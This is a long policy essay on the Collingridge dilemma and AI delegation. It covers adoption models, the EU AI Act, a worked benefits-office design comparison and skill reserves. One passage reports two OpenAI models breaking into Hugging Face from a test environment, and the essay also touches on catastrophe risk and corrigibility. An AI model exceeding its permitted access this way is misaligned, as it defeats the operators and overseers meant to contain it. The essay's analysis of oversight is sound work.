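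Gan examines two promises a regulator might make. One is to cap the risk of catastrophe in any month at close to 1%. The other is to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The numbers in the scenario come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75%.

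Without protection, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available (18 plus the permitted delay of 12). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can stay within both the risk ceiling and the permitted delay.

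Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing the models as originally planned. Because computing power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps both promises, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

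In this model, competition sets the deadline for acting, because the regulator cannot delay beyond the point at which a rival catches up. That makes the timing problem harder than in the benefits office, where the ministry can change the deadline by keeping its assessors. The 75% and the 8% are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. The comparison of dates is more useful, because it shows that anyone proposing a pause would have to establish that safety research can achieve enough before the deadline.

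### What the models assume about harm and who decides

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, harm eventually becomes clear, either because a disaster happens on a particular date or because a signal proves that the technology is harmful. Everyone then agrees to go back to the old technology. Gradual disempowerment would have no such moment, so people's influence could decline for decades without triggering a policy that reacts to disasters.

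The models also treat the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety. That is correct only to the extent that people would have noticed a harm if there had been one. Suppose the 20% chance of disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's example consisted of 8% for a harm that people would notice and 12% for one that nobody would notice. After 20 years without observed harm, the combined chance should fall to about 16%, not the 8% their formula gives, and it could never fall below 13%. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the same inference when they say the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looks premature because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That is a fair point about sudden harms, but it is only weak evidence against slow ones.

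Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that η, the chance that a sector cannot go back, does not depend on how many sectors have adopted. But an office that wants to go back can hire assessors from its neighbours only if they have not all delegated too. If η rises as more organisations delegate, each one that adopts makes it harder for the others to go back, and the best policy is to adopt more slowly than in the model. A single office would have no reason to consider this effect on the others.

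The basic models of adoption describe the best choice for one planner deciding for everyone. When many organisations decide separately, they may adopt too fast because others bear the harm, but they may also learn too slowly because others share the knowledge. Suppose 100 benefits offices face the third row of the table, with a 30% chance of harm, and each bears its own gains and losses. If all of them adopt, each can expect 0.43. But an office that lets the other 99 go first avoids the early loss, learns almost as much and can expect about 0.63. Every office therefore prefers to wait, so nobody learns anything and every office gets nothing. A ministry could prevent this by paying a few offices to go first and publishing what they find. That would cost little for faults that appear in a single office, provided that the offices can go back.

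## The argument over acting early or waiting for evidence

A government that cannot yet tell whether a form of delegation does serious harm risks imposing an unnecessary rule or imposing a necessary one too late. Economic models of adoption weigh these two mistakes using assumed numbers, and people in the policy debate mostly disagree about what those numbers are.

Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that an official must examine every claim the benefits office's software refuses. The officials would cost $3 million a year. If the software has a serious fault and the rule catches it, acting this year instead of next prevents $15 million of harm. Let p be the probability that the fault exists, and q the probability that a rule designed this early would catch it. Acting now is better on average if

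p × q × 15 > 3

The ministry should act once the fault is more than 20% likely if the rule is certain to catch it, or more than 40% likely if the rule has only an even chance of catching it. Advocates of early action mostly argue that delay costs more than the 15, or that the fault is more likely than the available evidence suggests. Those who prefer to wait argue that early rules miss their target, or that they cost more than the 3 because they are hard to repeal.

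Governments also have a reason to wait that has little to do with evidence. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most states worry more about overregulating AI than underregulating it, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

### The evidence dilemma

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of their social effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful interventions, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Governments commissioned the report series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The first edition, published in January 2025, used the same term and warned that waiting could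 make some harms impossible to prevent.

This restates Collingridge's dilemma about technologies that become hard to change, and usefully adds that rules can also become hard to change. Once the benefits office has hired officials to examine refusals and its supplier has built software for them, both have a reason to defend the rule, even if the officials find no mistakes.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not settle which mistake is worse. It does describe several developers acting before they had proof. In 2025 they released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Even a low probability of harm was enough to justify this, since the possible harm was enormous and the safeguards were a small burden by comparison. In most decisions about delegation, the difference between the possible harm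 and the burden of preventing it is smaller.

### The case for acting early

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) bases its case on the study of complex systems, such as financial markets, whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from their many interacting parts.

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can reliably forecast what AI systems will be able to do. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. But testers can measure many abilities before a model is released, so the claim is stronger when applied to AI's effects on society.

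Their next premise is that harm spreads through connected systems. A defect in a widely used model reaches every organisation that relies on it, and may spread from there into other systems. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, while information is still poor. The case for a strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. However, a shared model, unlike a virus, gives its developer a single place to fix the fault. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two models from all its customers within hours. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download.

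Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early only adds up. If a fault spreads to twice as many offices every month, waiting six months makes the problem 64 times as large, whereas starting a precaution six months early adds only six months of precaution. In that situation a regulator should accept weaker evidence before acting. Kolt and colleagues suggest, for instance, tightening safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

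But many harms grow steadily rather than doubling. If one office wrongly refuses 100 claims a month, waiting six months means 600 more wrongful refusals, and the harm from waiting and the burden of a precaution both grow by addition. That burden can also multiply if the precaution slows down a technology whose improvements build on one another. Kolt and colleagues make their claim only for certain cases, and treat the degree of connection between systems as a central consideration. Their argument therefore fits a fault in a model that thousands of offices share much better than it fits a gradual loss of assessors.

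### The case against demanding strong evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to people who want strong evidence before regulating. One example is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who in 2024 called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models.

Their first premise is that the available evidence leaves out some harms. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure. A record of safe operation can mislead them too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the next launch, and nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

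Gaps in the evidence do not show that the missing evidence would be alarming. Some researchers gain attention and funding by warning of danger, so bias can exaggerate the danger as well as understate it. The premise supports collecting better evidence but not assuming that p is high.

The second premise is historical. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". But the Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was rejecting existing evidence rather than asking for evidence that was missing. All the examples also involve harms that turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often calls for patience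 were right. Leaded petrol supports the premise better, because the industry did nearly all the research.

Their third premise is that requiring too high a standard of evidence blocks rules that would produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them document and report risks. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

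This concession brings them closer to their opponents than the title suggests. They quote 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 and wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", a term that hardly describes a duty to report incidents.

### The case for waiting and building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to drastic early action in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

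They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. If they are right, a government has time to learn, and C, the last practical date for an intervention, is a long way off. One reason for doubt, from Bengio and colleagues, is that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. This figure does not refute the forecast, because asking a chatbot for advice delegates far less than letting software decide claims. But slow change is harder to detect, so a government could waste much of the time it has to learn.

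Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. For example, if a government let only three companies offer powerful models, every benefits office would depend on one of the three. The argument is persuasive against such measures but much weaker against cheap ones, such as paying a few assessors to stay in practice.

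They describe their forecast as their median outcome and do not put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could accept the forecast and still want protection against a much worse outcome, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues expect other safeguards to fail sometimes, and their examples of resilience include strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. In the benefits office, resilience could mean emergency payments for people whose claims the software refuses, faster appeals, and regular practice at working without the system.

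The main attraction of resilience is that nobody needs to predict the fault. An emergency payment keeps a family housed whether the software misread a payslip or lost a file. Resilience also makes waiting less dangerous. Suppose emergency payments halved the harm of a year's delay, from $15 million to $7.5 million. A rule certain to catch the fault would then be worth imposing early only if the fault were more than 40% likely, compared with 20% without the payments.

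However, somebody has to pay for resilience before the shock, when the spending looks wasteful. Resilience also works best against sudden harms that people can recover from, and gradual disempowerment would be neither sudden nor recoverable.

### The case for watching closely and acting quickly

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by the chartered engineer prof serious (2026), makes a different argument for patience. The essay accepts engineering rules that guard against failures with a credible technical basis, but criticizes regulation based on conjecture about what AI might do.

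One objection to rules justified by uncertainty is that they restrict the testing that would reduce it. Casper and colleagues argue the opposite, that a lack of rules keeps everyone ignorant. The two arguments can both be right because they concern different kinds of rules. A ban on using software to decide claims would prevent anyone from learning how well it works, whereas a duty to publish the results of appeals would speed up learning. A rule could also allow the software to be introduced in stages.

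Another objection to acting early is that rules can affect a technology even after they are repealed. Engineers design systems to comply, and undoing those designs may be much harder than repealing the rule. This is Collingridge's entrenchment applied to regulation, and it makes an early mistake worse. But engineers also build on unregulated designs, so waiting entrenches choices too.

The essay also warns that regulation can protect established companies, because compliance often has a fixed cost. A $2 million cost would be 20% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue, but 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but a small firm's software can refuse a valid claim just as a large firm's can.

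Prof serious proposes an observatory, instead of speculative rules, with access to data on how people use a technology. It would collect reports of incidents and near misses, and could go directly to bodies able to quickly change a system or restrict its use. It could prompt action before anyone was hurt, because near misses and test results would count as evidence.

This is a good design for faults in a particular system, but it requires more early legislation than "waiting" implies. An observatory cannot demand a supplier's records unless a law allows it to, and nobody can quickly order a system off the market if parliament has not yet decided who may do so. Near-miss reports are also of little use for detecting aggregate effects, because a change such as an office deciding not to replace a retiring assessor involves no incident to report.

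### Measures that gather information

Both sides want better information. Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal, and prof serious would make developers and users report near misses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, asks policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

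Casper and colleagues offer the most detailed list, with 15 measures. These include registering advanced systems with the government, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and Britain and the United States had one each.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory documentation, partly because companies avoid creating records that could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against letting engineers put design dangers in writing, in case an opposing lawyer finds what they wrote. If the law requires every developer to document risks and lets courts compare companies' records, companies have less reason to stay silent.

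Developers could object that the paperwork is a burden, or that the information collected will later justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer the second objection by saying that restrictions would follow only if policymakers found the evidence persuasive, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. The burden depends on how a government writes the rule. An audit that the benefits office commissions while its software is running mainly gathers information. If the office must pass the audit before switching the software on, the audit also restricts use, and people who oppose early restrictions may reasonably oppose that requirement.

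Most of the 15 measures apply to developers, but aggregate effects come from the organisations that use AI. A government would also have to collect early indicators from those organisations, such as how many trained assessors they still have, and agree in advance which results would lead to action.

### The EU AI Act as a test of acting early

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it comes early enough to prevent harm while remaining flexible enough to allow innovation.

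The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended use. A model that can write poems and decide benefit claims has no single intended use, so negotiators later added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages.

The Commission then proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). These became law on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before most of the rules on high-risk uses were due to start. Together with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the amendments give the following position in December 2026:

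| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Apply; the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Apply; extra time for older systems to mark their output ended on 2 December 2026 |
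| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and access to public benefits | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

The early law addressed familiar problems better than new ones. Its high-risk category covers decisions about jobs, loans and public benefits, where the harms were well known long before AI. But the 2021 draft contained little on general-purpose models, and the eight original bans did not cover "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes.

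Lawmakers corrected the second omission fairly quickly. According to the Council of the European Union, it reached agreement with Parliament on the new ban on 7 May 2026, and the ban took effect less than seven months later. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Supporters of waiting can point out that lawmakers acted on evidence of real harm. Supporters of early action can reply that lawmakers moved quickly because they only had to add to a law that already provided for fines and regulators.

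The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive. New evidence about harm had little to do with it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervision, which were due in August 2025. The tools for learning are also late. Each member state now has until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test systems under supervision.

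A law can therefore come early but take years to protect people. The first high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. If benefits offices had stopped hiring assessors on the day of the proposal, and a tenth of those remaining had left each year, about half would be gone by then.

The transition rules may also encourage suppliers to sell early and then leave the design alone. A supplier that sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. However, the 2024 Act set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits office.

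Even information rules need somebody to enforce them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Developers' duties under the Act had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. Since August it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, but four months is too short to judge how well it uses these powers.

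Nobody can tell from the Act whether early restrictions on high-risk uses do more good than harm, because those restrictions have never applied. Companies may have dropped products or made them safer in anticipation, but there is no way to observe what they would have done without the law. One slow start also doesn't show that early rules must fail, since a single country with its regulators already in place might have moved faster. Other governments could learn from Europe's experience, although Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states distorts such learning.

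### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute disappears once people separate reporting duties from restrictions. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much warning regulators will get. prof serious expects near misses and early incidents to give them time to act. Kolt and colleagues think that a fault in connected systems could spread faster than regulators can respond. The amount of warning probably differs from one harm to another, so a person could sensibly want early limits on AI that controls a power grid and none on AI that drafts letters.

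The two sides also disagree about whether a mistaken rule is harder to undo than a mistaken delegation. The EU amended its AI Act within two years, which suggests that lawmakers can loosen a rule when industry and governments both want it loosened. The amendment is weaker evidence that they could tighten a rule against industry's wishes. Parliament could repeal an unnecessary inspection rule for the benefits office in months, but replacing most of the office's assessors would take years.

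The two sides disagree most deeply about what to do if the evidence never comes. A government might collect every incident report and still not know whether delegation, in aggregate, was reducing people's influence. In that case, those who want evidence first would not intervene, while those who favour early action would say that a lack of reported harm means little if nobody could have detected it.

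Some restrictions cost so little that the disagreement hardly matters. Suppose a country decides two million claims a year, and each costs $2 to decide by software or $20 by an official. Sending 5% of them to officials would cost an extra $1.8 million. Supporters of resilience could accept this as a way to keep a reserve of trained officials, and supporters of early action could accept it as a limit on dependence. The two sides would no longer agree if all the claims went to officials, because that would cost an extra $36 million and make most claimants wait longer, to guard against a harm that might not exist.

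## Collingridge's own answer: choose delegations that can be corrected

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma. He thought that people who adopt a new technology usually decide under ignorance: they cannot list every possible outcome, let alone say how likely each one is. They therefore cannot work out which choice is best on average. But they can ask how soon anyone would notice if a choice turned out to be wrong, and how hard it would be to correct, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct.

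The economic models of adoption also favour keeping options open, but only when a calculation based on a probability of harm shows that doing so is worthwhile. As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge thought that such probabilities hide ignorance. He wanted to keep options open because he did not trust the calculations.

Collingridge took this view of error from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can never prove a scientific theory, and that science advances when researchers find mistakes and discard theories that fail. Collingridge applied the same reasoning to decisions. Nobody can prove in advance that delegating benefit claims is right, so the office should arrange to find out quickly if it is wrong.

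Collingridge took incrementalism, a way of making policy through small changes to what already exists, from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. The people affected object and adjust to one another as the changes proceed, which prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. Small changes can still add up to a large one. Collingridge turned this into a strict rule that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. The rule would allow sending a few more claims to software each year, but not dismissing every assessor at once.

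### Four criteria

Collingridge's recommendations overlap, but they apply to different things:

- Ease of correction is a property of a decision. People can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and easy to repair.
- Controllability is a property of a system or a whole line of technology. It measures how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can change its direction, beyond fixing particular errors.
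- Flexibility is the range of choices that remain open after the decision.
- Insensitivity to error is a property of the outcome. People can find and remedy a mistake quickly, and having made it would "make little difference to the final pay-off".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes a passage in which Collingridge calls ease of correction, controllability and flexibility equivalent. They usually go together, but not always. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, so its choice of supplier was fairly easy to correct, but the switch gave it no new ability to work without AI.

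Three measures make the criteria more concrete. Monitoring, which Collingridge defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error", determines how long a mistake stays hidden. Response time runs from the discovery to the moment the remedy takes effect, and control cost is the price of applying the remedy. If a fault does harm h each month, stays hidden for d months and takes r months to remedy at a control cost of c, the mistake costs

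h(d + r) + c

In the passage Croy quotes, Collingridge wrote that controllability usually comes with "high control costs", but Genus and Stirling report that decisions that are easy to control have a low control cost. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to the upfront cost of being able to correct mistakes, and the second to the cost of making a correction when one is needed.

Collingridge also claimed that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing what will happen to it. If he was right, the criteria avoid much of the information problem. The benefits office can count its suppliers and assessors in its first month, even though it cannot yet know which claims its software will get wrong.

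### Two designs for the benefits office

As before, software costs $2 a claim and an official costs $20. Suppose the office decides two million claims a year and each official can decide 5,000. All the figures in this comparison are illustrative.

In the lean design, one supplier's software decides every claim. The office employs no assessors, and nobody reviews the decisions. In the mixed design, officials decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the software's answer. Two suppliers each handle half of the rest, and both also process the officials' claims so that the office can compare the results. For every claim, the software records which facts and which rule led to the decision.

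Now suppose an update makes one supplier's software misread irregular earnings, so that it wrongly refuses one claim in 200. Each wrongful refusal does $1,500 of harm. In the lean office, the fault shows up only in appeals. The office needs 18 months to establish a pattern and another seven months to install a different system. In the mixed office, the faulty software wrongly refuses about 42 of the 8,300 claims that officials also decide each month. The office is sure of the fault after three months and needs one more month to move the work to the other supplier.

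The office must then find the people it wrongly refused. If the software refuses a fifth of all claims, the lean office has to re-examine 833,000 refusals at $20 each, and it has no assessors to do the work. It must also pay perhaps $3 million for the new system. The mixed office can search its records for refusals that depended on irregular earnings. If there are 5,000, checking them costs $100,000, and moving the work costs another $200,000.

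| | Lean design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the fault | 18 months | 3 months |
| Response time | 7 months | 1 month |
| Wrongful refusals by then | 20,800 | 1,600 |
| Harm from those refusals | $31.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Control cost | $19.7 million | $0.3 million |
| Flexibility: options if a supplier fails | Look for a new supplier | Use the other supplier, or train more officials |
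| Controllability: time to put an official on every refusal | Unknown, as nobody there knows the job | 2 years |
| Running cost per year | $4 million | $7 million |

Checking 400,000 refusals a year would take 80 people, and the mixed office has 20 assessors. The two years in the mixed column is the time it would take to reach 80 if each assessor can train one newcomer a year. On insensitivity to error, the fault costs the lean office $51 million in all, nearly 13 years of its running costs, while it costs the mixed office $2.7 million, less than five months of its running costs.

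The mixed design costs an extra $3 million a year, whether or not anything goes wrong. The officials cost $1.8 million, and running both systems on the officials' claims costs about $0.4 million. Higher prices add another $0.4 million, because each supplier charges 10% more for handling half the volume. Keeping records and testing the switch between suppliers costs the remaining $0.4 million. The design is worth its price if such a fault would occur more often than about once every 16 years.

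The second supplier may be less useful than it looks, because both suppliers could have the same fault if they build on the same underlying model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that dependence on a few models creates a single point of failure. The officials would still discover a shared fault within months, but the office could not escape it by switching suppliers, and 20 people could not take over the work of 400.

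### Paying for mistakes that may never happen

Collingridge accepted the objection that flexibility gives up economies of scale, but he thought a mistaken decision could cost more than the scale had saved, as it does in the lean office.

Falling AI prices will make this argument harder to win inside an organisation. If software cost 20 cents a claim, the lean design would cost $0.4 million a year and the mixed design about $2.9 million. The gap would narrow from $3 million to $2.5 million, but the mixed design would cost seven times as much as the lean one, up from less than twice as much. A finance director comparing the cost per claim would probably see the assessors as waste, although they would be as useful as before.

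Croy's deeper objection is that nobody can decide how much correctability to aim for without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which is the knowledge Collingridge said people lack. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it. Croy also rejects the advice to maximise the number of open options. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so the goal should be to keep the useful ones, and judging which those are takes some ability to predict.

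This objection succeeds against a rule of always choosing the most correctable path, but it is weaker against the mixed design. The office only needs to know whether the probability of a fault is likely to be higher than one in 16 a year, and its experience with human officials gives it a rough idea of how wrongful refusals happen. Croy himself ends up defending a weaker rule, that when people are developing several alternatives, at least some should be easy to correct.

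He also applied the idea to AI thirty years ago. In education, he preferred programs that help teachers decide over "expert systems" that decide for them, because teachers can adapt to unusual students and learn from single cases. He allowed that this preference might not hold if computers came to rival human judgement and learning. On many tasks they now do, so the case for keeping people involved must now rest on their ability to notice when the system is wrong and take over, rather than on their being better at the work.

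Speed can also matter more than flexibility. Croy gives the search for an AIDS cure as an example, and Genus and Stirling see a similar tension between incremental change and the urgent, large-scale changes that climate change demands. A benefits office with a backlog of hungry families might reasonably switch most claims to software in a week. Doing so would give it a stronger reason to keep its assessors employed, at least until it had seen some results.

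### Who does the correcting

In 1984 Ron Johnston, another scholar of technology policy, charged Collingridge with separating technology from society. Genus and Stirling find Collingridge's reply the following year somewhat defensive. They think he should have paid more attention to the closed dealings between policymakers and large firms through which inflexible technologies get built.

The two office designs support Johnston's point, but they also show that the criteria can still be used. Both offices could run identical software, yet mistakes are hard to correct in one of them because it has a single contract and lacks assessors and records. Anyone applying Collingridge's criteria to delegation therefore has to examine the organisation as well as the model. They should also ask how the organisation came to be designed that way, since a minister and a supplier may have agreed on the lean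 design in private.

Genus and Stirling see a more serious gap in Collingridge's failure to explain how to determine who counts as affected, or how to make sure that people with little power are heard. Collingridge wrote in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But vetoes can also block corrections. A supplier could use its veto to keep a faulty system running, and claimants who like fast payment could use theirs to stop the office from slowing down to protect those it wrongly refuses. Genus and Stirling conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is "by democracy itself". This conclusion identifies what Collingridge's account lacks, but not how a benefits office should provide it.

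In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) offers a more practical requirement, that evidence of a problem must reach a body that has to give a reasoned response and has the power to act. Tran imagines a hospital that could easily move to another AI system, but where no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. The hospital would score well on flexibility and still not correct its mistakes. In the benefits office, the rules might require a tribunal to publish its findings on repeated errors and the director to answer within a month. This wouldn't settle whose interests should prevail, but claimants would at least know who had decided and why.

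### When people stop noticing errors

Collingridge mostly wrote about technologies such as power stations, which don't affect the public's ability to judge them. His approach relies on people being able to find errors, and delegation to AI can weaken that ability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention and eventually lose the skills they would need to judge its work. The colonoscopy studies suggest that this loss of skill may be real but temporary, at least among people who learned the job before using AI.

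Skill can decline even in an organisation that takes errors seriously. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the less the staff's skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on keeping them in practice. In a numerical illustration, staff and a weak checker together catch 86.8% of errors, while staff and a strong checker catch 99.3%. When the checker fails, staff used to the weak one catch 75% on their own, and staff used to the strong one catch only 21.5%.

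The organisation in this model bears the full harm of every error it misses, so carelessness does not explain the result. The strong checker is also the better choice on average, since over a long run of good and bad periods the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with it and 15% with the weak one. Someone who cares only about the average should accept the loss of skill, but someone who worries about a long failure, or about a fault that nobody recognises, should not. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions in effect gives priority to these worries, so it can mean accepting more errors in ordinary times.

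A compromise is to require that staff can always catch some minimum share of errors without help. In the same illustration, a minimum of 50% adds nothing to the total cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15%. The organisation must also have the skill before a failure, because training that starts afterwards would come too late. Suppose skill declines by 10% a quarter and new training takes four quarters to help. To have the skill of 20 assessors throughout that time, the office must start with the equivalent of 27 (20 / 0.9³).

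The mixed design avoids part of the problem because its officials decide claims full time from the beginning. *The Institutional Window* (2026) explains that people build fallback skill by working through cases, not by approving them. It adds that nobody can detect the loss of this skill from the output, because the AI keeps the quality uniformly good. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among checked cases and testing whether staff find them with the checker switched off. The tests should also count false alarms, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

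### Proposals to keep people and alternatives ready

Some professions already have rules for keeping skills in use. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. It is also important to record how much people practise. In 2016, government auditors found that the American aviation regulator had been encouraging pilots to fly by hand but was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

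Recent proposals would bring similar rules to AI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that AI would otherwise do, even if that is somewhat less efficient, and giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond their ability. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI. Its model also implies that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. That estimate seems far too pessimistic for deciding benefit claims, as long as someone can still teach the job.

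Employers may not keep enough skill on their own. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists measures that organisations use to preserve it, such as AI-free settings and requiring workers to commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. In the paper's model, such measures lower output now in return for skill later, and workers can take that skill to another employer. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, but if workers care a lot, a firm may invest more to attract them, mainly in those who are already good. A benefits office has less reason to train assessors if neighbouring offices will hire them away, which is a reason for the ministry to pay for the reserve.

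*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that AI should take over work that gives people no real chance to exercise a capacity that matters, in reply to the possible objection that all this merely protects old routines. It argues that preserving human capacity is urgent when a decision is consequential, others treat it as a human or institutional judgement, and the people affected need a way to get reasons or a revision. For example, refusing a benefit claim meets all three conditions, but typing the refusal letter does not.

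Rules on portability, the ability to move data and work to another supplier, address flexibility. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch. But a customer with the right to leave may still be unable to. Tran points out that a customer may have to rewrite applications, move large amounts of data and retrain staff. Tran treats a tested migration as much better evidence that a customer can leave than a termination clause or a list of other suppliers. Such tests cost money every year, as they do in the mixed design.

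Requirements that people can stop an AI system mainly shorten response time. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can intervene and override them. AI researchers also use Collingridge's word "corrigible", in a narrower sense, for a model that does not resist correction or shutdown. An organisation might still depend too heavily on such a model to switch it off. Tran describes a hospital whose oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but which has no safe way to provide the service without it. The committee would therefore be reluctant to suspend the system.

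### How large a reserve

A small reserve is enough to find faults in a particular system, but not to end a society's dependence on AI. If the number of benefits assessors can double each year, a country that keeps 5% of them needs a little over four years before officials can decide every claim, while a country that keeps a quarter needs two.

For an office with two million claims, keeping a quarter of them would add $9 million a year to the cost of using software alone, five times as much as keeping 5%. The 5% reserve pays for itself by catching ordinary mistakes, but the larger one would mostly protect against gradual disempowerment, so an office that considered only its own errors would have little reason to pay for it.

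## Anticipatory governance

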